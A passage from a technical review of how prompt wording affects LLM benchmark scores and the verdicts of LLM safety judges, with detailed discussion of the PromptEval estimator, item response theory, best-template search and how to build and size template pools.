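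| Model tested | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Largest gap from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Because the responses were fixed, $c_i$ did not change, and all of the variation came from $h_i$ and $f_i$. The last column compares prompts with the same structure and the same choice about a persona. In one such pair for DeepSeek V3, the prompt that opens with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" gave a rate of 20.3%, and the one that opens with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content" gave 37.5%. The figures for GLM-5 warrant some caution, because elsewhere in the paper a check on unreadable verdicts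 found an overall gap of 6.4 points, not the 18.6 in the main results.

One of the three wordings was the strictest in almost every comparison, so rewording acted mainly like a change of threshold that raised or lowered most models' rates together. The clearest differences between models therefore remained, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts. The order of models with similar rates depended on the prompt. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under some prompts and less safe under others.

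The effect of the judge prompt also varied widely by subject. Between the most lenient and the strictest prompt, the harmful response rate changed by 39.6 points for copyright requests and 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so its shift changes the overall rate by about 10 points and probably explains most of the instability. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, but not whether a synthesis route does. The 4.3-point change is still large relative to the average rate of 5.5% for chemical and biological requests. The rate for harassment did not change because the judge found no harmful responses under any prompt.

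Zhang collected no human labels, so nobody can say whether 13% or 37% is more accurate for DeepSeek V3. The median of the 12 results would not settle this either, because it depends on which wordings Zhang wrote.

### Rewording or a different standard

The 12 prompts share a definition of harm, but no independent reader checked that they are equally strict. "Potential harmfulness" and "harmful content" may not mean quite the same thing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) addressed this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by having three annotators certify that each rewritten safety policy was equivalent to the original. They tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe. They also ran identical prompts repeatedly and subtracted the rate at which the judge's label changed between runs.

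Certified rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline in four small, cheap judge models. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of them, almost always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength, but their own numbers don't support that. The 9.1% may also be high for ordinary use, because ambiguous cases make up half of their main sample but only about a tenth of the source benchmark. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess flips.

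Given these results, a good part of Zhang's 24-point gap probably comes from wordings that led the judge to apply stricter or more lenient standards. A published rate is still hard to interpret, because two evaluators could each write a sensible judge prompt, grade the same responses, and report 13% and 37%.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, took up the question that *Flaw or Artifact?* leaves open, namely how much sensitivity the judge itself adds. They gave 25 judges 880 items with human labels, each under two wordings of the instruction, and measured

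$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on an identical prompt}.$$

One judge, Claude Haiku, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when it saw an identical prompt twice and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. Averaged over judges, the loss was 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 and 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement is true. The loss was smaller for choosing the better of two responses or the more relevant of two passages, and the researchers could not establish that it was large enough to matter in practice for those tasks. Merging the five coherence ratings into high and low removed about 59% of the loss, so a yes-or-no verdict is a safer choice than a rating where the test allows it. Lower agreement does not necessarily change the average score, because changes in opposite directions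 cancel out.

The numbers on the rating scale also affect the score. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the scale and kept the responses, judge and criteria fixed. After conversion to a range of 0 to 100, the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a scale of 0.74 to 1.48. The second scale is unusual, but an ordinary scale of 0 to 100 also gave an average of 93.3, lower than the 0 to 5 scale.

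The wording of a judge's prompt can still change the verdict when the judge is run several times. In a small trial in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges graded ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts, and for several questions the majority verdict changed with the prompt.

### Judges and the style of a response

Like text matching, an LLM judge can make the tested model look sensitive to its prompt when it isn't. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two responses was safer. In one test, both responses contained the same unsafe content, and the only difference was that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version had a net win rate of 97%, and most of the other judges favored it by 39 points or more.

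The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, in which the responses came from two different models and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. This shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 points, while swapping the order of the two responses shifted it by up to 29. These judges date from 2024 or earlier and compared pairs of responses instead of judging each one alone, so the effects on a current harmful-response rate may differ in size.

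A judge that scores responses as less harmful when they open with an apology can distort comparisons between templates. Suppose a polite template leads a model to apologize first more often but to disclose just as much harmful content. The judge will record a lower harmful-response rate under that template, and the evaluator will report a prompt effect that comes from the judge. In the formula, $h_i$ again depends on the template.

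Panels of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it, even when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked three judges partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. Checking a judge against human labels is not enough to rule out bias either, because the judges that agreed most with people were not consistently the least affected by the features that cause it.

### What a distribution has to vary

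Maia Polo and colleagues define the performance distribution over the templates given to the tested model, whose answers are scored by "some grading system" that stays fixed. In a separate trial, they kept the prompts to four models fixed and varied the judge's template instead, giving GPT-4o-mini 100 different templates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the judge templates, though they had chosen models of similar ability, which makes changes in ranking more likely. Some judge templates also raised or lowered the scores of all four models together, as in Zhang's results.

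A fuller notation gives each mark a third subscript, $k$, for the judge prompt:

$$S_{ik} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ijk}.$$

An ordinary performance distribution varies the tested model's prompt template $i$ but keeps the judge prompt $k$ fixed. For a model like DeepSeek V3, the distribution could be narrow and centred near 13% under one judge prompt, and equally narrow but centred near 37% under another. Adding more templates for the tested model would not reveal this difference.

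Where a test has stored answers, varying the tested model's template is probably enough if the scorer works equally well under every template. An evaluator can check this by hand-marking a sample of responses from several templates, as Hua and colleagues did. Sampling from a single template would not reveal scoring failures that occur only under others.

Tests of harmful behaviour need to vary both the template and the judge prompt. The judge model is also worth checking, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that in one category, advice on regulated subjects, one judge labelled most responses unsafe while other judges did not. The extra work is modest because an evaluator can regrade stored responses without rerunning the tested model. For example, with ten templates and five judge prompts, each item needs ten responses and 50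 gradings.

An evaluation report should separate variation across templates, which describes how the model behaves, from variation across judge prompts, which describes uncertainty about the measurement. If the two are pooled, readers can't tell whether a high quantile comes from a template that draws out harmful responses or from a strict judge. Human labels can reduce the variation across judge prompts by showing which ones are too strict or too lenient, but they can't remove variation in the model's behavior.

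## How PromptEval estimates a distribution of scores

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million answers from each model, compared with 14,000 for a single template. PromptEval, a method by Maia Polo and colleagues, collects only a small share of those answers, often around 1%, then fits a statistical model to their marks and uses it to predict the remaining marks.

An evaluator with a full table of marks $Y_{ij}$ can compute the template scores $S_i$, their distribution $F$ and its quantiles $Q(p)$ directly. When 99% of the cells are empty, the evaluator has to estimate every $S_i$ first.

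### Choosing the cells

An average MMLU subject has about 246 items, so its table for 100 templates has 24,600 cells. If the budget were 200 answers and the evaluator picked cells at random, about 13 templates would get no answers and about five would get five or more.

PromptEval balances the sample instead. At each step it picks a template at random from those with the fewest answers so far. Among the items not yet used with that template, it then picks one at random from those with the fewest answers. After 200 steps every template has two answers and no item has more than one. After 1,600 steps every template has 16 answers and every item has six or seven.

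Balancing gives each template the same number of marks, but one template may still get two easy items and another two hard ones. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) says an average over part of a benchmark is often unreliable because it mixes up the model's performance with the difficulty of the questions drawn. Any estimate based on two marks per template therefore has to correct for difficulty.

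### A model for the missing marks

Educational testers have a standard tool for this problem, a family of statistical models called item response theory. It separates how able a test-taker is from how hard the questions were, so that pupils who sat different questions can still get comparable results. In PromptEval the templates take the place of the pupils. Each template has a number $\theta_i$ for how well the language model does with it, each item has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

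$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If $\theta_i$ equals $\beta_j$, the chance is 50%. A template with $\theta = 0.5$ has chances of 88%, 50% and 12% on items with difficulties of −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. For a better template with $\theta = 1.5$, the chances are 95%, 73% and 27%. The better template has a higher chance on every item, and the gain here is largest on the item where the first template's chance was 50%.

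The simplest model in the family is the Rasch model, in which every template and every item has its own free parameter. It is fitted by ordinary logistic regression, which finds the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that make the observed marks most probable and takes seconds on a laptop.

The example has only 200 marks from which to estimate 346 unknown numbers. Each item also has at most one mark, and a fit can match a single mark perfectly by pushing the item's difficulty towards plus or minus infinity, whatever the template. A pure best-fit calculation would therefore give no information about the templates. A working fit needs a penalty on extreme values, which keeps items with little data close to the average. The paper's fitting formula doesn't include this penalty.

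Describing the templates by their features reduces the number of unknowns. Instead of a free $\theta_i$ for each template, PromptEval can use

$$\theta_i = \psi^\top x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing template $i$, and $\psi$ is a list of weights that all templates share. Maia Polo and colleagues tried three kinds of description. The simplest records surface features, such as the number of line breaks, colons, dashes and capitalized words. Another is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers, cut down here to 25 numbers per template. For the third, they trained the embedding model BERT on marks from half of the language models and tested the result on the other half. That took 70 hours of training and about 350 more to find good settings.

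With embeddings, PromptEval fits 25 weights instead of 100 separate template values, and even a template with no marks gets an estimate from its text. This matters on LMentry, a benchmark of simple language tasks with at least 226 templates per task, where a budget of 200 answers leaves at least 26 templates with no marks. All versions keep a separate difficulty for each item, because item embeddings brought no improvement in early tests.

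### From predictions to quantiles

Once the model is fitted, the estimate for a template combines the marks it has with predictions for those it lacks. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of items that the evaluator has run with template $i$, then

$$\hat S_i = \lambda_i \times (\text{average observed mark}) + (1-\lambda_i) \times (\text{average predicted chance on the other items}).$$

Take a test with 10 items and a template that the evaluator has run on two of them, both answered correctly. If the model predicts an average of 0.55 on the other eight, the estimate is

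$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.64.$$

A plain average of the observed marks would be 1.00. On an MMLU subject with two marks per template, $\lambda_i$ is 0.8%, so the estimate comes almost entirely from predictions. The observed marks then affect the estimate mainly by changing the fit.

PromptEval treats the estimates $\hat S_i$ as if they were the true scores, sorts them and reads off the quantiles.

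Plain averages estimate the distribution badly when each template has few marks, even if the templates don't differ at all. Suppose all 100 templates have a true score of 60% and each gets two marks. About 16 templates will then average 0%, 48 will average 50% and 36 will average 100%. The estimated 5% quantile is 0% and the estimated 95% quantile is 100%, although the true distribution has no width.

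### What the consistency theorem promises

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that PromptEval is consistent. As the numbers of templates and items both grow without limit, the chance that an estimated quantile is off by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The same holds for the average error over all quantiles.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the numbers that describe templates and items must stay within fixed bounds. Second, every template must leave the same number of items unseen, and this number must keep growing, fast enough that the number of templates does not grow exponentially faster. Third, the marks must follow the logistic model, and the fitted weights must approach the true ones as the data grow.

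The last condition, that the weights converge, is the most important. Standard results guarantee this if the number of weights stays fixed, but every version of PromptEval tested in the paper has a separate difficulty for each item, so the number of weights grows with the benchmark. For those versions, the theorem assumes convergence without proving it.

Nor does the theorem say how accurate an estimate will be at a given budget. One step of the proof shows how far away a useful guarantee is. Even if the evaluator knew every $\theta_i$ and $\beta_j$ exactly, the real marks on the unseen items would differ from the predicted chances by luck. For $I$ templates with $m$ unseen items each, the proof bounds the chance that any template's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

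$$P(\text{some error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2I\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 templates and 244 unseen items, the bound falls to 5% only when $\varepsilon$ is about 13 percentage points. With all 14,000 MMLU items, it falls to 5% at about 1.7 points. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such bounds suggest. But PromptEval returns estimates without error bars, and a convergence theorem can't replace them on a test with 250 items.

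The same luck also makes the estimated distribution too narrow. In the earlier example of a subject with 250 items, a fifth of the items switch randomly between right and wrong from template to template. The true scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which puts the 5% and 95% quantiles about 2.3 points from the median. A perfectly fitted model would give each of those 50 items a 50% chance of being right under every template, so it would predict almost the same score for all 100 templates. Its 5% and 95% quantiles would therefore each be about 2.3 points too close to the median.

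Whether this is an error depends on the question. The top template in the full table leads by luck and would probably not lead on new items, so someone interested in lasting differences between templates might prefer the narrower distribution. But $F$ is defined on the actual marks, so the estimate misses both of its tails. Noise in the fitted template values instead makes the distribution too wide, which is a greater risk for the Rasch version than for versions with few weights.

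The theorem also applies only to the templates in the pool. An accurate 5% quantile across 100 templates that differ only in punctuation does not measure how the model would respond to a different kind of prompt.

### Templates that succeed on different items

PromptEval's model is additive, with one term for the template and one for the item and nothing for the combination. With a single template this assumes very little. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) makes the equivalent point for a single language model, for which the formula is just another way to write each item's chance of a correct answer. The assumption starts to matter with a second template. For any two templates, the difference in log-odds is

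$$\log\frac{P(Y_{1j}=1)}{P(Y_{1j}=0)} - \log\frac{P(Y_{2j}=1)}{P(Y_{2j}=0)} = \theta_1 - \theta_2,$$

which does not depend on the item. If template 1 has a better chance than template 2 on one item, it must have a better chance on all of them.

Templates 1 and 2 in the small invented table break this rule completely. Template 1 succeeds only on items 1 and 2, and template 2 only on items 3 and 4. Each template has two successes and each item has one, so a Rasch model fitted to these two rows gives every cell a 50% chance of success. The model matches both templates' benchmark scores but predicts individual results no better than chance.

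The missing combination term also affects the score estimates when most cells are empty. If the evaluator ran template 1 on items 1 and 2 only, and the model predicted 0.5 for the others, the estimate would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of the true 0.50. Running only items 3 and 4 would give 0.25, and running one item from each pair would give 0.50. Random sampling makes the overestimate and the underestimate equally likely, so they cancel on average, but they add noise to each template's estimate and can make two templates with identical scores look 50 points apart.

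Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model to each MMLU subject separately, which avoids part of the problem. A template can then raise scores in chemistry and lower them in law without violating the model's assumptions, as long as its effect is uniform within each subject.

Other researchers have made different assumptions about the same kind of table. Romanou and colleagues split the variance using a model in which each prompt change has its own effect on each item, with no effect common to all items. This is the opposite extreme from PromptEval. Such a model could describe templates 1 and 2, but it could not predict an unseen mark from the same template's results on other items. Messing's model includes both kinds of effect. On MMLU, its prompt-related terms together explained 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average score, or 6.1% in a logistic version.

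Those small shares depended on leaving out one template. The template lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. If Messing had kept the template and counted those responses as wrong, the prompt-related share would have been 70%. A single broken template can matter much more than the choice between an additive model and a richer one.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) offers only indirect evidence of how large combination effects can get, because it compared reasoning strategies and language models, and switching either changes far more than switching a template. Across several benchmarks, interactions between the system and the individual item were among the largest sources of variance, while repeating the same run accounted for about 1% of the variance.

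### Accuracy on three benchmarks

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks. They needed tables with every cell filled so that they could hide most of the marks and compare PromptEval's estimates with the true values.

| Benchmark | Language models | Tasks | Items per task | Templates | Share of cells in 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 57 | about 246 on average | 100 | 0.81% |
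| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 15 | 100 | 136–188 | 1.15% |
| LMentry | 16 | 10 | 26–100 | 226–259 | 0.88% |

BIG-bench Hard is a set of varied tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average person. For each task and language model, the researchers drew five random samples at each budget of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 answers. They measured the error by sorting the true and estimated scores separately and averaging the gaps between them. If the true scores are 50%, 50% and 75% and the estimates are 48%, 55% and 70%, the gaps are 2, 5 and 5 points and the error is 4 points. The error doesn't depend on which template got which score, so an estimate could swap the best and worst templates without increasing it.

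All versions of PromptEval had much lower errors than the plain average, and those that used template features generally did best. Off-the-shelf embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks, but counts of surface features did poorly on LMentry. Specially trained embeddings did slightly better in some cases, such as when estimating extreme quantiles on MMLU from few evaluations, but Maia Polo and colleagues expect off-the-shelf embeddings to be more practical in most cases.

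With template features, 200 answers were enough to estimate the median accurately, which in most cases was less than a hundredth of the answers needed to fill the table. The 5% and 95% quantiles generally needed more. For 100 templates on MMLU, the researchers estimated that accurate quantiles require as many answers as two to four single-prompt runs. On an average subject, two runs are about 490 answers, or about five per template.

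The result for the median is less impressive than it sounds. An evaluator could average all 200 marks and assign that score to every template. If the true average is 60%, this pooled average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it estimates the median decently. On a subject with a 10-point spread, its error over all quantiles would average about 3 points. Maia Polo and colleagues compared PromptEval with separate averages for each template but not with the pooled average, which would have been harder to beat at small budgets. The pooled average doesn't measure the width of the distribution, so the tails are a better test of PromptEval, which needs the most data there.

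These accuracy results apply to single tasks. Scores differ much less between templates across all of MMLU, so a 2-point error, which is tolerable when scores spread over 10 points, would be as large as the entire difference between templates. Errors were also higher on MMLU subjects with many more items than average, where the same number of answers has to be used to estimate the difficulty of more items. The researchers recommend collecting more answers for those subjects.

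PromptEval's advantage shrank when the test was repeated with a fifth of the templates, which for MMLU means 20. A budget of 200 answers then gives each template ten instead of two, which cuts the standard error of each template's plain average from about 35 points to 15. With five or ten templates, an evaluator who can run every template in full has little reason to use PromptEval.

PromptEval can also estimate how scores vary with the judge's prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval with 100 judge templates, using 16 grades per template, or 1,600 of a possible 80,500. AlpacaEval grades can be fractions, so they rounded each one to 0 or 1 to fit the model. The table gives the average error over all quantiles, in points of win rate.

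| Model whose responses the judge graded | Plain average | PromptEval, Rasch | PromptEval, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command | 6.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 6.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

An error of just over 1 point would be small compared with the differences Zhang found between judge prompts, so estimating a distribution over judge prompts need not take much compute either.

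Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. If a model gives a harmful response to 3% of requests, 200 answers will contain about six harmful ones, too few to show which of 100 templates are worse, however good the statistical model is. A safety test with a low harmful-response rate will therefore need many more answers than these benchmarks did to estimate its upper quantiles.

### Finding the best template

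Developers often need to find only the best template, not the whole distribution. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) introduced a set of methods for it called TRIPLE. FormatSpread keeps a separate estimate for each format, while TRIPLE also uses similarities between prompts. In two example tasks with 30 prompts each, prompts with similar embeddings had similar scores. Larger budgets raised the chance of finding a good prompt, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the paper recommends starting with a small budget and increasing it only while that helps.

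Maia Polo and colleagues used their own model in the same kind of search. In each round, the program estimates every remaining template's score, drops the weakest and uses the next part of the budget on the rest. They measured regret, the true score of the best template minus that of the chosen one. PromptEval had lower regret than TRIPLE with each kind of template description, although neither method's regret exceeded a few points.

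A search can have low regret without finding the best template, since several may be nearly tied. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially at small budgets. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus a margin for uncertainty. This method was more robust where scores were noisy and remained competitive where they were stable. The winning template's estimated score is also likely to be too high, because the search favours templates that happened to do well on the items they were tested on. Before publishing that score, a developer should measure it again on fresh items.

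Dividing answers among prompts more cleverly may bring only modest gains. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) looks for prompts that do well on several goals at once. In one test with 30 candidate prompts for a summarization task, its better variant at each budget beat dividing answers equally by 2% to 4% on a measure of the quality of the trade-offs found.

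### Later estimators

Newer work has loosened PromptEval's assumptions in several ways, though mostly for tables that don't have templates as rows. BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), predicts missing scores in a table of language models and benchmarks. It starts with an overall level and an offset for each row and column, like an additive model, and then adds two products of a row number and a column number:

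$$\hat S_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + u_{i1}v_{j1} + u_{i2}v_{j2}.$$

One such product would be enough to describe templates 1 and 2. If the templates have values of $+1$ and $-1$, and the four items have values of $+0.5$, $+0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$, then adding each product to a level of 0.5 reproduces all eight marks.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead gives each version of a judge's prompt its own slope, which sets how much the rating changes with the quality of the response. In PromptEval, a slope for each template would allow one template to do better on easy items and worse on hard ones. Either extension adds unknowns for every template, and two marks per template would hardly be enough to estimate them. Even if the additive model is wrong, it may still be the best choice at 200 answers. The richer models are worth trying at several thousand.

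The lack of error bars is the more pressing gap. Messing's method provides them for the average score but not for quantiles. It starts with a pilot of 30 MMLU items, estimates how much variance comes from each source, and uses those estimates to decide whether to collect the next answers from new items, new templates or repeats. In a test with 200 items and four templates, the method added items first. When the items ran out, it moved on to other templates and eventually roughly halved the error, while an evaluator using one template could not reduce it further. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time, so they were slightly wider than necessary.

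NIST, the US standards agency, has endorsed related statistical models for ordinary benchmark scores. Its *New Report* (2026) uses generalized linear mixed models to analyze 22 frontier language models. These mixed models can combine a logistic formula like PromptEval's with the assumption that item difficulties come from a shared distribution. That assumption keeps the estimated difficulties of items with few marks close to the average, as the penalty does in a Rasch fit. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that they rest on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

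*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, an interval that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops. The interval is for one language model's average correctness on a fixed benchmark, so an evaluator would still need a way to extend it to a distribution over templates.

Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) reused PromptEval's MMLU data in *N²-Bench*. They arranged the results as a table of 15 language models by 57 subjects, in which each cell holds the distribution of scores over the 100 templates. They then hid some cells and estimated them from similar rows or columns. To estimate a language model's distribution in law, for example, the program finds other language models with similar distributions in the subjects where both have results, and averages their distributions for law. The estimates improved as the share of visible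 cells rose from 30% to 70%.

This method needs more evaluation results than PromptEval. A visible cell contains results for all 100 templates, so even the smallest setting used about 30% of the table, while PromptEval used around 1% of each cell. Chin and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly. The methods could be combined, with PromptEval estimating some cells and the neighbours supplying the others, but errors in PromptEval's estimates would then carry over into the other cells. The evidence for PromptEval's accuracy still comes mainly from its original paper and from language models that are now old.

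*CollabEval* (2026) also uses other language models' past results to predict how a new one will do on individual questions. A new model might resemble one predecessor in mathematics and another in creative writing, and the method can weight each accordingly. Reusing past results seems safer for item difficulties than for template effects. A hard question is often hard for many language models, but Maia Polo and colleagues found that models agreed little on how to rank the 100 templates within a subject, with Kendall's W never much above 0.25. An evaluator could therefore take item difficulties from older results and spend the budget on learning how the new model responds to each template.

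## Which prompts should be sampled

PromptEval estimates quantiles for whatever pool of templates it receives. With a different pool, the same model can have a different median score, even if both estimates are accurate. Maia Polo and colleagues say that choosing the templates is the key challenge that remains once evaluators stop relying on a single prompt. They add that each prompt matters less in a large pool. This does not hold if most of the prompts are nearly the same.

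### A pool full of near copies

Suppose a developer's usual prompt scores 70% on a test. The developer makes 90 templates from it by adding a space or swapping in a synonym, and all 90 also score 70%. Ten other people each write a template from scratch, and these score 45%, 48%, 50%, 52%, 54%, 55%, 57%, 60%, 62% and 64%.

When the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the ten independent templates take places 1 to 10 and the copies take the rest. The median is the 50th score, 70%, which is what the developer would have reported from the house prompt alone. Every quantile from 11% upward is also 70%. The lower scores from other people's prompts appear only in the bottom tail, where the 5% quantile is 54%. The median would be 70% whatever the ten templates scored, because they can shift the copies by at most ten places.

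Weights can correct this. If template $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to 1, the distribution becomes

$$F_w(x) = \sum_{i:\,S_i \le x} w_i,$$

and the quantiles follow from it as before. An ordinary performance distribution gives every template the same weight. If the 90 copies instead share the weight of one template, the pool has eleven equal entries and the median drops to 55%.

Most researchers delete near copies instead. Maia Polo and colleagues generated 10,000 variants with ChatGPT for their trial with judge prompts, then cut them to 100 by removing those that were too similar. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, filtered by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. But similar text doesn't guarantee similar scores. The two stereotype-task formats that differed only in the character after each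 field name scored 78 points apart, and an edit-distance filter might delete one of them. An evaluator could instead run two templates on older models and check whether the models succeed on the same items with both.

### Ways to build a pool

A hand-written grammar like FormatSpread's gives the best assurance that all templates have the same meaning, but it doesn't vary the wording. Whoever writes the grammar also unintentionally sets the sampling weights. If it lists ten separators with dashes and two with colons, a uniform draw will contain five times as many dashes as colons, regardless of how often people type each.

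A language model can paraphrase a prompt to vary its wording, but the paraphrase may change the task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) checked its paraphrased judge prompts in several ways. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 out of 1, and three language models gave average similarity ratings of 79% to 84%. Human annotators, asked whether two prompts required the same evaluation task, gave an average of 76 out of 100. That is a good score, but some pairs may still ask for slightly different things, which the automatic measure alone would not have shown. Paraphrases also get worse as more are requested, which is why *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) stopped at ten.

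Paraphrases written by a model may also share that model's style. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had three language models write about 40 prompts per task and found that human-written prompts gave largely comparable score distributions, which is the best evidence against this worry. Their prompts averaged under eight words, though, which leaves little room for style. Paraphrases may also produce narrow score distributions on newer models, since paraphrasing barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores in Brittlebench.

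Modular generators split a prompt into parts and vary each part separately. *PromptSuite* (2025) is a general framework for doing this, and evaluators can add new parts and new types of change to it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias tests, combined three headers, three sets of instructions, three footers and two orders of the parts into $3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 54$ variants of each prompt. It left the benchmark's own text unchanged and warned that automated paraphrasing could introduce biases specific to the paraphrasing model.

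The 54 variants are less diverse than you might expect, because they combine only eleven options. Each header appears in 18 of them. If the model handles one header poorly, a third of the pool scores badly, and the low quantiles mainly reflect that header. A modular pool also leaves out prompts that don't fit its skeleton, such as a bare question with no instructions.

Logs of real use record which phrasings people write and how often, so they are the only one of these sources that can supply realistic weights. They are awkward to use. A real message has no separate template, so the evaluator has to remove the user's question and fit a benchmark item into what remains. Logs also come from people using an earlier model, and they contain few examples of the rarest and most dangerous requests.

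*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, made more modest use of logs, comparing the lengths of its test prompts with those of real chat messages. Fifteen volunteers also each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) simulated users instead. It turned 14 facts from user profiles, such as income and credit card debt, into first-person statements. A language model then combined one, three or five of these into an introduction to the user's question, with five phrasings of each combination. This adds personal context that benchmark prompts usually lack, but the model's phrasing may not match how people write.

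### How many prompts are enough

Once an evaluator has defined a pool, it may be too large to run in full. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, proposed a way to decide how many prompts to draw from it. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all meaning-preserving versions of a benchmark's prompts, $\mu_1$ the model's mean score over that set and $\mu_2$ the variance. A random sample $\mathcal{S}'$ of $n$ versions gives a reliable evaluation if, for both quantities,

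$$P\big(\,|\mu_i(\mathcal{S}') - \mu_i(\mathcal{S})| > \epsilon\,\big) < \delta.$$

Lior and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the estimate should be within one percentage point of the true mean at least 90% of the time.

Nobody can compute the true mean and variance over every possible rewording, so the evaluator runs a cheap reference model on many versions of the prompt, such as 100, and treats the results as the truth. For each smaller $n$, the evaluator draws subsets of that size and records how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of the full set. The required number, $n^*$, is the smallest $n$ at which the 95th percentile of these errors is no more than $\epsilon$. This is slightly stricter than the definition, because it allows only 5% of samples to exceed $\epsilon$. The evaluator then runs every model of interest on $n^*$ randomly drawn versions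 and reports the distribution of scores, preferably as a box plot showing the median and the middle half.

Lior and colleagues applied this to five models that were leading or widely used in early 2025. The standard deviations below, in percentage points, are the square roots of their published variances.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, mean | GPT-4o, standard deviation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mean | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard deviation |
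|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 41% | 3.0 | 43% | 2.0 |
| SimpleQA | 47% | 1.7 | 37% | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 85% | under 1 | 86% | under 1 |

On GPQA Diamond, the two models' score distributions overlap heavily, so a well-chosen prompt could put either model ahead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores varied far more than GPT-4o's.

Some of this variation doesn't come from prompts. Each SimpleQA run also drew a new sample of 1,000 from about 4,000 questions. This sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which accounts for most of GPT-4o's 1.7 but not Claude's 7.0. Lior and colleagues don't break Claude's figure down by type of change. GPT-4o also ran at temperature 1 and Claude at temperature 0, so GPT-4o's scores include more random variation between runs.

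A rough formula shows what these figures imply for sample size. If a model's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across a very large pool, the mean of $n$ prompts stays within $\epsilon$ of the truth 95% of the time when

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

For a one-point margin, that gives about 35 prompts for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same benchmark, and 190 for Claude on SimpleQA. The reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a standard deviation of only about 1 point on SimpleQA, so it would need about four prompts. With four prompts, Claude's mean on SimpleQA would have a standard error of 3.5 points. Lior and colleagues found that a small Llama model was a reliable guide to a larger one, but their own SimpleQA figures suggest that this doesn't extend to models from other developers. An evaluator would do better to estimate $\sigma$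 from a pilot on each model.

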